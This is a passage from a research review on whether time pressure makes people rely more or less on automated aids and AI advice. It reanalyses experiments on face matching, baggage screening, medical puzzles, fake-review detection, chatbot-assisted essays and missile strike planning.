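Hurried participants seem to have taken a different shortcut, relying on the weapon's usual location. Seventy percent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the picture, which participants could learn from experience. With 5 seconds, they were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in its usual place than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, location made no difference. Payne and colleagues described similar behaviour, in which hurried people concentrate on the most important information, and a person can do that without giving a machine any more attention.

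Rieger and colleagues suggested that they did not find what Rice had found because Rice's time limits were much tighter, their own aid was only moderately reliable, and their task was fairly easy. People working alone were right on 88.3% of bags, slightly more than the aid's 85%, so participants had good reason not to depend on it.

That argument is stronger for the people with 10 seconds. Averaged over trials with and without the aid, their sensitivity to weapons was 2.81, compared with 2.59 for the aid alone and 1.96 for people with 5 seconds. The people with 5 seconds were therefore worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, and had more reason to rely on it. They may not have known how far their performance had dropped. But they were right almost as often as the aid overall, so they had little to gain by deferring to it. This was not a strong test of whether hurried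 people defer when doing so would help them.

Results were more favourable to the aid in a simulated medical task. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people looked for target letters in an artificial medical image, again by uncovering it with a mouse. They worked alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure varied between trials in the first experiment and between blocks of trials in the second. In both experiments, time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people using the aid.

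People searched less when they were short of time, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey interpreted this as following the aid without checking it thoroughly. That reasonably describes the aid's effect, but shorter searches under time pressure don't by themselves show reliance, since people working without the aid also have to stop sooner. To show that hurry increases reliance, researchers would need to find that the aid shortens searches more when people are hurried. The luggage experiment made that comparison and found no such difference.

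### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

In the drone and luggage tasks, it is often hard to tell what people would have decided without the aid. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked participants to answer both before and after seeing the advice. The 129 participants, all US residents recruited online, judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs of unfamiliar faces showed the same person, as half of them did. Passport officers do roughly the same task, but probably few if any of the participants had done it professionally.

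Each pair of faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. In earlier research, people without a time limit usually took five or six seconds over such a decision, so 2 seconds was short and 10 was ample. Participants answered on a six-point scale, saying whether the faces were the same or different and whether they were guessing, thought it probable or were sure. They then saw their answer beside the aid's and gave a final one. Neither answer had a time limit, but participants could not look at the faces again.

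The aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and participants knew this figure. Hua and colleagues based the aid on a real face recognition system that had classified every pair correctly. They introduced errors by reversing the system's answer on the six pairs closest to its cutoff between "same" and "different", two at each viewing time.

The accuracy figures before the advice in this table follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report:

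| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the advice | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Improvement, in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Switch rate | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

The aid helped at every viewing time, and significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. Having only 2 seconds lowered performance by 4.8 points without the aid and by 2.2 points with it. People switched significantly more often after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10, but the difference between 2 and 5 seconds could easily be due to chance.

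Hua and colleagues predicted that hurried people would also accept more of the aid's errors, but they found no significant increase. On the pairs where the aid was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 44.4% of the initial level at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 seconds and 31.1% at 10 seconds. The reductions were larger at the two shorter times, as predicted, but the researchers warn that they had little data because the aid made only two errors per condition.

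We can estimate how often people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. With only two possible answers, every switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. At 2 seconds, 17.7% of answers changed and accuracy rose by 14.8 points, so about 16.3% of answers changed from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. At 10 seconds, the corresponding figures were about 13.5% and 1.3%. Nearly all of the new mistakes must have come from the aid's errors, since people hardly ever moved away from its advice. There were roughly 49 new mistakes at 2 seconds and 43 at 10, out of 258 chances in each case.

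A difference of six decisions across 129 people is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure. If we treat the decisions as independent, the result is compatible with anything from about 4 percentage points fewer new mistakes under time pressure to about 9 points more. The experiment therefore does not show that hurried airport staff will catch as many of the machine's errors as unhurried staff.

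Another reason for caution is that Hua and colleagues had already run a preregistered experiment with the same aim and an easier set of faces. The results followed the expected pattern but were not statistically significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that participants had done too well alone for the aid to help much, so they preregistered a new experiment with harder faces. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with the smaller benefit that Tunstall and Rice found for easy targets. Still, the effect was significant in only one of the two experiments, and it was small in that one.

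### More disagreement or more deference

The title of the face experiment attributes the extra switching to reliance, but Hua and colleagues also point out that hurried people had more initial mistakes to correct. To find out whether hurried people also became more likely to defer to the aid, we need to divide the switch rate by the rate of disagreement.

If the person's errors are independent of the aid's, the two disagree at a rate of *a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*), the denominator of the earlier formula, where *h* is the person's accuracy and *a* is the aid's. With *a* at 92.3%, this gives disagreement on about 39% of pairs at 2 seconds and 35% at 10, which means people switched in about 45% of disagreements at 2 seconds and 42% at 10. Across all pairs, the switch rate was 2.9 percentage points higher at 2 seconds than at 10. If people had switched in the same share of disagreements at both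 viewing times, the extra disagreement alone would have produced about 1.8 of those points, or 60% of the difference.

This calculation assumes that every switch was towards the aid, which is nearly true, and that people were initially as accurate on the pairs the aid got wrong as on the others, which is false. Hua and colleagues had chosen those pairs because they were difficult for the real system, and they were difficult for people too. Participants gave up a right answer on 138 of the 774 occasions (17.8%) when the aid was wrong. That was about 40% of their right answers on those pairs, so they must have started with only about 44% right, compared with 65% overall.

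The estimates of new mistakes at each viewing time allow a rough correction. Dividing them by the reported falls in accuracy implies that, on the pairs the aid got wrong, people were initially right about 43% of the time at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 and 54% at 10. The table shows how this changes the results:

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, assuming equal accuracy on all pairs | 39% | 37% | 35% |
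| Share of those disagreements in which people switched | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| Disagreement, using the corrected accuracy | 36% | 34% | 33% |
| Share of those disagreements in which people switched | 49% | 50% | 45% |

After the correction, more disagreement explains only about half of the extra switching, and greater deference explains the rest. Neither split is precise, because the correction depends on few decisions and on rounded averages. But on both sets of assumptions, people were no more deferential at 2 seconds than at 5. If time pressure increased deference in this experiment, it did so by only a few percentage points, and deference did not rise steadily as the pressure increased.

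If deference did increase after a brief look at the faces, slightly more guessing could explain it without any change in what people thought of the aid. People switched far more readily when they were unsure. Assuming that they were right on about 44% of the aid's errors at every level of confidence, they switched in roughly 70% of disagreements when they had been guessing, 45% when they had thought their answer probable and 25% when they had been sure. Hua and colleagues describe the confidence data as fairly similar at all three viewing times, so extra guessing is unlikely to have had a large effect.

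The face task also left out some of the ways in which time pressure might increase deference. People had no deadline when they considered the advice, and the faces had disappeared by then, so nobody could check the advice against them. An officer checking a passport can look at it again when the machine disagrees, if there is time.

### Why the person and the aid do worse than the aid alone

In all of these experiments except some of Rice's, people with a highly accurate aid did worse than if they had accepted all its recommendations. In the face experiment, the aid alone would have made 774 mistakes over about 10,000 decisions, but participants using it made about 2,100. They avoided roughly 200 of the aid's mistakes but added about 1,550 of their own on pairs that the aid had judged correctly.

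The added mistakes were nearly always wrong answers that people had given before they saw the advice and then kept, although Hua and colleagues describe this as overruling correct advice. People switched to the aid's answer in about half of the disagreements in which it was right and about 40% of those in which it was wrong, so their relative AI reliance was about 0.5 and their relative self-reliance about 0.6. They could barely tell when the aid was right, which is unsurprising because they did not have the faces in front of them.

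Since participants could not tell good advice from bad, they should have followed all of it. The aid was right in about 90% of disagreements, and in at least 80% of those where participants had said they were sure, because their "sure" answers were wrong about a quarter of the time. Overruling the aid was not justified at any level of confidence on the scale. Participants knew the aid's accuracy but had not been told that their own was only 65%.

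People probably underuse these aids for reasons beyond poor knowledge of their own accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite another experiment in which people fell short of 100% even though the aid they were using was always correct. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a general tendency to disregard imperfect aids even when their advice might help. People may notice the aid's occasional blunders more than their own, or feel they should contribute something because they were asked to decide. These experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

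The shortfall was different in the luggage experiment with the mouse, where the aid was slightly worse than the people using it. Accuracy fell from 88.3% without the aid to 86.3% with it. Based on the reported averages, people were right on about 90% of the bags with weapons with or without the aid, but their accuracy on safe bags fell from about 87% to 83% when they had it. The aid's false alarms seem to have misled them, while its correct alarms did not help them find more weapons.

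People could have used even this modest aid better. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* points out that an aid's misses and false alarms affect people's dependence on it differently. The two kinds of error also call for different amounts of checking. In each block of 60 bags, the aid declared 23 safe and was right about 22 of them. It flagged 37 and was right about 29. If people had accepted every "safe" verdict without searching and searched only the flagged bags, as accurately as they did when working alone, they would have been right on about 92% of bags. That is better than either they or the aid managed alone, and they would have had 38% fewer bags to search.

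Such a policy would suit a hurried screener particularly well, but the participants could not easily have discovered it, because they knew only that the aid could make both kinds of mistake. A screener who followed it would also miss every weapon that the aid missed, one in 30 here, and an airport might not accept that even if overall accuracy improved.

The participants' own judgements can still be useful when their final decisions are less accurate than the aid's. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a computer combined independent decisions by people and face recognition systems, and did better than either. A formula can give each judgement a fixed weight, which may be harder for people who have just formed an opinion, especially if they get no feedback on how often their opinions are right.

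Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might remedy people's reluctance to depend on highly reliable aids, and in their experiments it apparently did. But if hurrying people at best makes them accept nearly all of an aid's advice, an organisation could get most of the benefit by letting the machine decide. Organisations usually keep a person in the process to catch the machine's mistakes. Even when people in the face experiment knew how accurate the aid was and had unlimited time to consider its advice, they reached the right answer on only a little over a quarter of the pairs it got wrong.

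## Experiments that limit time before or after AI advice

In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people had to rush their first look at the photographs but could take as long as they liked to consider the aid's answer. In practice, time is often short after the advice appears. A doctor may examine a patient for ten minutes before a program's warning appears, then have a few seconds to decide how to respond.

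### Two phases that can run short

Researchers can separate these situations with a two-phase design, in which people give their own answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) calls this a two-step workflow and compares it with a one-step workflow, in which people see an X-ray and the AI's findings together. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues tested a variant that shows the advice only if it differs from the person's first answer. This would skip the second phase whenever the person and the AI agree.

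Some invented numbers show why it matters which phase is short. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, and a person gets it right 85% of the time with a long first phase and 70% with a short one. The aid is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. With enough time to consider the advice, the person switches in half of the disagreements. With a short final phase, the person gets through the advice in only half of the disagreements and keeps the first answer in the others. The switch rates are then:

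| | Long final phase | Short final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Long first phase | 14.5% | 7.3% |
| Short first phase | 19.0% | 9.5% |

An experimenter who shortened only the first phase would report that time pressure increases switching to the aid's answer, while one who shortened only the final phase, or both phases, would report that it reduces switching. The person's opinion of the aid is the same in all four combinations of short and long phases.

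### More following with more time for the advice

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time before AI advice ("initial observation time") and the time after it ("final decision time"). They used two kinds of task, spatial reasoning and estimating counts.

Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision, but the effect of the first phase's length depended on the task. Swaroop and colleagues, describing the same results, report that a shorter final phase usually reduced reliance, while a shorter first phase did not consistently increase it. Participants tended to keep their first answers, and Cao and colleagues write that participants had more "agency" when a task engaged them in logical thinking.

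This is the clearest result against the view that people rely more on a machine when they have less time. It has several possible explanations, which have different implications for real systems.

The simplest explanation is that changing an answer takes more work than keeping it. Someone who has counted 40 objects and then sees the AI's figure of 60 has to consider which count is wrong, and may want to recount part of the picture. If time runs out first, the answer stays at 40. The theory of keeping the first answer predicts this, and the explanation doesn't assume that the person distrusts the AI.

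People may also hesitate more over machine advice. In the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, people took longer to respond to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Someone who needs six seconds to be persuaded but has only three will appear to reject AI advice that they would have accepted with three more seconds.

For the counting task, anchoring on the person's own count gives the same prediction. If people anchor, many will move slightly towards the AI's figure under time pressure, whereas under the first explanation some will move as usual and others not at all. Both patterns can produce the same average weight of advice, but the spread of individual answers could distinguish them.

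All three explanations depend on what happens when a person has not finished thinking. In a two-phase experiment, people naturally fall back on the answer they have already given. Many automated systems have a different fallback. In the drone simulation by Liu and colleagues, for example, the system accepted the aid's boxes if a student ran out of time. If a system acts on its own recommendation unless the operator objects, the same slowness would result in the advice being followed, right or wrong. Cao's result therefore does not show that hurried operators will resist a machine, since they may just stay with whatever answer was in place when time ran out.

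The result also concerns how often people followed the AI, not how well they chose when to follow it.

### Countdown clocks and sick aliens

Swaroop and colleagues compared giving people advice before they answered and giving it afterwards. Participants played a doctor prescribing medicines to aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules. One rule might be that tranquillisers suit an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and another might be that certain visible symptoms imply low blood pressure. The best medicine scored 1, one that worked but addressed fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and any other scored 0.

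The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70. It briefly explained each recommendation by naming the intermediate symptom that led to it. Participants either had no AI, saw its advice before answering, saw it after giving an initial answer, or got a random mixture of these three conditions.

In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. About half saw two countdown clocks. One showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when advice came after the first answer. The second clock turned red at zero, but nothing else happened. Both groups had the same total time, so the clocks made time feel short without reducing the time available.

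| | Score, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Advice after an answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often a person's answer matched the AI's when the AI had recommended a wrong or weaker medicine. As they had predicted, time pressure significantly increased over-reliance when the advice came first (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, over-reliance was also significantly higher when people saw the advice first than when they saw it after giving an answer.

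Over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure when the advice came first and by 8 points when it came afterwards. The reported standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 9 points on this 10-point difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The results therefore don't quite show that time pressure increases over-reliance only when the advice comes first.

Over-reliance also didn't fall when advice came after an answer, although Cao's result suggests it might. However, the final phase probably wasn't short, since these participants averaged 55 seconds per alien, less than the recommended time for the first answer alone. The measure also counts a match with the AI as over-reliance even when the person had chosen the same poor medicine before seeing the advice. If hurried people more often settle for the first medicine that works, they will match the AI's weaker recommendations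 more often without relying on it.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found a much smaller effect. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks, and over-reliance on advice that came first rose from 0.51 to 0.56, which was not significant (p = 0.13). People who began without clocks sped up when the clocks appeared and stayed faster after they were removed. Like the carry-over in Rice's students, this probably shrank the measured effect, so Swaroop and colleagues used separate groups in the later experiment.

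### What the extra over-reliance cost

When people saw the advice first, those under time pressure matched faulty advice much more often, but their score fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for people without an AI. People under time pressure scored 0.51 alone, far below the AI's 0.70, so much of the faulty advice they accepted probably replaced answers that would have been poor anyway. With advice first, they scored 0.74, higher than either they or the AI scored alone.

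The faster group also treated more aliens. At 41 seconds and 0.74 points per alien, a person would treat about 29 in 20 minutes and score nearly 22 points. A person who got advice after giving an answer would treat 22 and score about 17 points. However, the faster group also lost more points to poor prescriptions, about 8 compared with 5. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on whether leaving a patient untreated is worse than treating one badly, and the answer would differ between a crowded emergency room and a pharmacy.

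Without time limits, people in the mixture, who saw advice only some of the time, over-relied on advice that came first more than people who saw it on every puzzle. Earlier researchers had called this a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time limits, perhaps because people who always had the advice then relied on it just as heavily.

Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into two equal groups, over-reliers and the rest. People who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half, with or without a timer, and they answered faster. Unlike the over-reliers, the other group scored higher than both the AI alone and people alone.

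Matching a poor recommendation lowers a person's score by definition, which explains part of that contrast. Swaroop and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the first half of the session to sort people and the second half to compare their scores, and the pattern mostly held. This doesn't show that a tendency to defer causes the pattern, because people who find the puzzles hard would also match the AI's mistakes more often, and they would still find the puzzles hard in the second half. None of the personality questionnaires significantly predicted who over-relied.

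In the mixture group under time pressure, over-reliers scored about 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. For the others, getting the advice first was quicker and about as accurate. A designer could have the system hold back its recommendation on hard cases from users who have tended to accept bad advice, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis and nobody had yet tested this approach.

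### A deadline and a penalty

Participants lose nothing by ignoring a timer that only recommends a pace. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith tested both a deadline and the threat of losing money. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written to deceive, which people do little better than chance. Participants judged a review, saw the AI's answer, and then judged it again.

The paper exists in two versions with different conclusions. The first, from 2024, had the subtitle *Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. It analysed 85 crowdworkers, of whom 40 received a fixed payment and 45 lost part of a bonus for each wrong answer. They lost 80 cents of a possible 2 dollars on some reviews and 10 cents of a possible 1 dollar on others. When the larger sum was at stake, they switched to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay did (p = 0.008). When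 the smaller sum was at stake, they more often gave up correct answers for wrong advice.

Even then, the evidence for the subtitle was weak. The main effect was 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference between the groups and 1 means complete separation. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the penalty. People facing a penalty changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay. But the experimenters had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, so switching to its answer more often could not improve accuracy much.

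For the later version, from 2025, Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people and had each work under three conditions: no pressure, a financial penalty, and a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. One group saw no explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw highlights on the words that had influenced it, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT. The earlier benefit of the penalty did not reappear. Haduong and Smith now concluded that payment pressure slightly harmed appropriate reliance, and rejected their hypothesis that it would help.

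Under the 30-second limit, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both fell, although the drops were statistically significant only for people who saw ChatGPT's explanations. Accuracy also fell slightly. Together, the first two drops mean that people accepted more of the bad advice and less of the good, so they were worse at telling the two apart. The rate version of the accumulation model predicts this pattern. Haduong and Smith say that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and one participant said they "just went with it" on the timed reviews, but more reliance alone would not explain why people accepted less of the good advice.

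The way the explanations were produced may have contributed. Haduong and Smith asked ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive, whichever the AI had predicted, so even wrong predictions came with fluent justifications. People who saw these explanations became better at telling good advice from bad when they were not under pressure, perhaps by checking the explanations against the review, but pressure cancelled that benefit.

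Haduong and Smith attribute the harm to anxiety about the deadline, and compare it with athletes choking at critical moments. They note that participants rushed despite having plenty of time to spare. If they are right, feeling hurried did more harm than any actual lack of time. But their surveys covered attitudes to risk and trust in the AI, not anxiety, so fear of failure remains a guess here, as it does in the stress experiments.

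The penalty, unlike the deadline, slowed people down. Those with money to lose spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed, probably because they had no reliable way to spot a fake review however long they looked. The threat of loss is closer to fear of failure than the deadline was, and Kruglanski and Freund also found that haste and fear of being wrong have opposite effects.

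Another paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes: Assessing the Influence of Stakes on User Reliance Behavior in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), also found no benefit from higher stakes. Its participants accepted more wrong advice when more was at stake, although this was only a trend. They resisted both right and wrong advice more when they took longer to decide.

That last finding seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, whose participants followed the AI more when they had more time. But Cao and colleagues set the time available, whereas these participants chose how long to take. People generally need longer to overrule advice than to accept it, as Strickland's aircraft experiments showed. The slower decisions may therefore have taken longer because the person already disagreed with the AI, in which case we couldn't infer from them what a longer deadline does.

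### A human adviser for comparison

If hurried people follow AI advice more, they may do so because it comes from a machine or because they follow any advice more. Van Rossum's master's thesis, *Under Pressure* (2025), compared these explanations. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human expert. Each person saw advice at both 60% and 80% accuracy, and worked both with enough time and under time pressure.

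With enough time, people tended to go against the 60%-accurate AI's advice. Time pressure reduced this tendency but did not make people rely more on the 80%-accurate AI. With a human adviser, by contrast, time pressure increased agreement only when the adviser was 80% accurate.

Being less averse to poor advice was probably an improvement in this task. When there are two possible answers, advice that is right 60% of the time is better than a guess, so someone with no other information should lean slightly towards it. Leaning against it before studying the pattern is a mistake. People with enough time seem to have discounted the AI's advice more than its errors justified.

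The result also fits poorly with the simplest version of the accumulation theory. Van Rossum found that advice acted mainly on the starting point, so a fixed bias against the AI should have had more effect under time pressure. It had less, so time pressure apparently changed the bias itself. Perhaps hurried people had no attention left to remember which adviser had let them down. The thesis divided 74 people between two kinds of adviser, so it offers little evidence about why the results differed between humans and machines, and the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

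### When the first answer is two weeks old

A two-phase design is much less informative if people have forgotten their first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 small images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again while seeing an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images in each session.

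Few of them can have remembered their figures after two weeks. The experiment therefore measures reliance in two phases, but at the moment of decision the AI's number was the first one the expert had in mind. Anchoring predicts that time pressure should then increase reliance, and it did. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{normalised weight} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

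It averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in about 7% of cases. This did not become more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger.

Some of the increase in the weight may have nothing to do with the AI. The formula ignores direction, so an expert who moves away from the advice still gets a positive weight. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60%, and the expert ignores it. If the expert's second estimate is randomly 5 points higher or lower than the first, the normalised weight averages about 0.21. If time pressure makes the estimates less steady and the difference grows to 10 points, the weight averages about 0.38, so the expert appears to rely on the AI nearly twice as much while still ignoring it.

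Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. In this model too, the AI had more influence under time pressure. The model takes direction into account, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A hurried first estimate is a noisier guide to what the expert thinks of an image, so some of the influence attributed to the AI may really come from the expert taking a second look. A third session in which the experts re-estimated the images without AI, again with and without time pressure, would show how much of the change is noise.

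### Chatbots and longer tasks

A chatbot's output is less clear-cut to accept or reject than a recommended medicine. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. Using seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, participants had to write an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the local water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in an early trial without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average.

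Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the first third of the session, throughout, in the last third, or never. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy the documents were, and lost points for errors, invented content and repetition. The table also gives the average share of an essay's words that overlapped with the chatbot's replies, calculated from the reported figures and counting people with no overlap as zero.

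| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Word overlap, 10 min | Word overlap, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28% | 34% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 32% | 42% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 28% | 26% |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | – | – |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal as a whole was highly significant, although none of the differences in essay score between individual groups at 30 minutes was significant on its own.

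The group with late access and 10 minutes resembles Cao's participants with a short final phase. This group had about three minutes and twenty seconds to consult the chatbot after working alone, and added only 0.68 arguments on average in that time. Of these participants, 38% described being unable to use the chatbot effectively. They scored lower than people with no chatbot. That difference could be chance, but help that comes so late may take more attention than it is worth.

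Writers under time pressure did not clearly take more of their wording from the chatbot. Among those who had the chatbot from the start, word overlap was lower with 10 minutes than with 30, perhaps because they had asked it fewer questions. These results don't support the idea that a short deadline makes people rely more on the chatbot, but word overlap is a crude measure of reliance. Two people summarising the same document will share many words, and a writer can borrow an argument without borrowing its phrasing.

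Given 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started without the chatbot produced about two more arguments that it had not mentioned (1.8 more with late access and 2.1 more with none). Those who had it from the start produced almost no more (0.3 and 0.1). This second group also remembered less of the documents than people who never had the chatbot, and the difference was significant when it was available throughout. People can therefore let an early answer replace their own search, which is automation bias in the sense used here, even without time pressure.

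For still longer tasks, some researchers already treat the effect of time pressure as established. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools while programming, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build web applications. It argues that a valid measure should give higher scores to the one-hour group, because there is "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance. The seven works it cites for this include those by Swaroop, Haduong and Rosbach, but not Cao and colleagues' work. A higher score in the one-hour group would be hard to count as new evidence of the effect, since the experimenters assumed the effect in order to test the measure. If that group did not score higher, they could not tell whether the measure or the assumption was wrong.

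### Effects by phase

The table compares these experiments with the face-matching study by which part of the decision was short of time. Only Cao and colleagues shortened the time for weighing advice while varying the time for the first phase separately, so the evidence that time pressure at that point makes people follow advice less comes from their two tasks. Most of the increases in following advice come from experiments in which the advice was the first answer people had in mind.

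| Study | What was short | Task | Measure | Effect of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | First look | Matching faces | Switch rate | Rose slightly |
| Cao and colleagues | First look | Spatial reasoning, counting | Following the AI | Depended on the task |
| Cao and colleagues | Time to weigh the advice | Spatial reasoning, counting | Following the AI | Usually fell |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Whole decision, by countdown clock | Logic puzzles | Over-reliance | Rose |
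| Swaroop and colleagues, advice after an answer | Both phases, by countdown clock | Logic puzzles | Over-reliance | No clear change |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn the bonus | Spotting fake reviews | Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Both fell, clearly only with ChatGPT explanations |
| van Rossum (thesis) | Time to judge | Visual patterns | Lean towards or against an AI's advice | Less aversion to poor advice, no more use of good advice |
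| Rosbach and colleagues | Time per image | Estimating tumour cells | Normalised weight of advice | Rose slightly |
| Zhi and colleagues | Whole task | Essay from documents | Word overlap with the chatbot | No clear rise |

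## Simulations of military, aviation and medical work

Most participants in the experiments on flagged targets and AI advice were students or online workers who dealt with one picture or puzzle at a time. Simulations of real work add competing duties and changing orders, and some involve trained officers, pilots or doctors. Researchers varied the time available in several of these simulations, but not in the two with pilots. Those two can show how busy or hurried people use advice, but not how much the hurry changed their use of it.

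### Re-planning a missile strike

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied the planning of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes. The planner pairs missiles on several ships with a list of missions. Each missile must carry the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also covers the most important missions, uses missiles that are likely to hit, and takes them from ships that will soon return to port. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the absolute requirements but was usually not the best possible.

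The analysis covered 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each planned two strikes, with five minutes for each. In one, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the order of priority, leaving the participant 90 seconds to re-plan. The task was dynamic only in a limited sense, because the situation changed once, and the change came from an instruction rather than from anything the participant had done.

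The odds of using the automation more often were twice as high in the version with the late message (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If half the participants had used it at least once in the calm version, doubled odds would mean that about two-thirds did so in the version with the late message. Boussemart and colleagues concluded that people use automation more under time pressure.

A simpler explanation is that the late message also gave people a second plan to make. Someone who asks for the computer's help once per plan will ask once in the calm version and twice in the other, however much time there is. The researchers found that people used the automation about equally in the first three and a half minutes of both versions, so a harder scenario does not explain the increase. But this check cannot separate the effect of having less time from the effect of having a second plan to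 make. That would require another group that receives the same message and has five minutes to re-plan.

Asking for the automation's plan is also different from relying on it. The best plan under time pressure came from a participant who asked for the computer's plan, judged it good enough, and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

Boussemart and colleagues also looked for a change of strategy. They grouped mouse actions into runs of three, such as browsing, evaluating and selecting, and found three patterns that made up about 85% of all interactions. None of these patterns became significantly more or less common under time pressure, and the quality of the plans did not change significantly either. Perhaps 90 seconds was long enough, or perhaps the automation made up for the lost time. The study could also have missed a real change, because it had 16 participants who were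 still learning the task.

Participants' comments afterwards are more informative about the effects of hurry. Several realised that they should have used the automation after the message, but said they had been under too much pressure to think clearly. This is under-reliance caused by haste, and it resembles the experience of the essay writers who got a chatbot only in the last few minutes. Some others had refused the automation from the start because they disliked an unfamiliar algorithm that the experimenters had described as imperfect, and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers thought these people seemed to suffer most from the change of orders.

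At the other extreme, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to designing flight plans with a computer accepted the automated plan as good enough. People who worked this way changed their approach little under time pressure. So for many participants, habit and training had already determined, before time ran short, whether they would use the automation.

### Twelve seconds to check a vehicle

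The strike planners' automation never broke the absolute requirements, so the planners had few opportunities to accept plainly wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft provided such opportunities in the vehicle task and directly varied the time available. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe the task, a participant compares two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. These criteria are weighted, so one may count for 80% on an easy mission, while two may count for 45% each on a hard one. Rain and other conditions along a vehicle's path raise or lower its scores, and some of the conditions on the map are irrelevant. The aid makes this comparison and recommends a vehicle, so a participant who wants to be sure it is right has to repeat much of the work.

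People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) summarise this result in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* as a fall in how often people detected the aid's errors. This is closer to over-reliance than anything in the strike-planning study, though missed deadlines may account for some of the fall if they counted as errors in this study too.

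The higher workload that people reported at 12 seconds is consistent with their still trying to check the advice, since accepting all of it would have been easy. But people may also find a task demanding because they feel they are doing it badly, so the ratings don't show whether they were checking.

### Cadets deciding whether to attack

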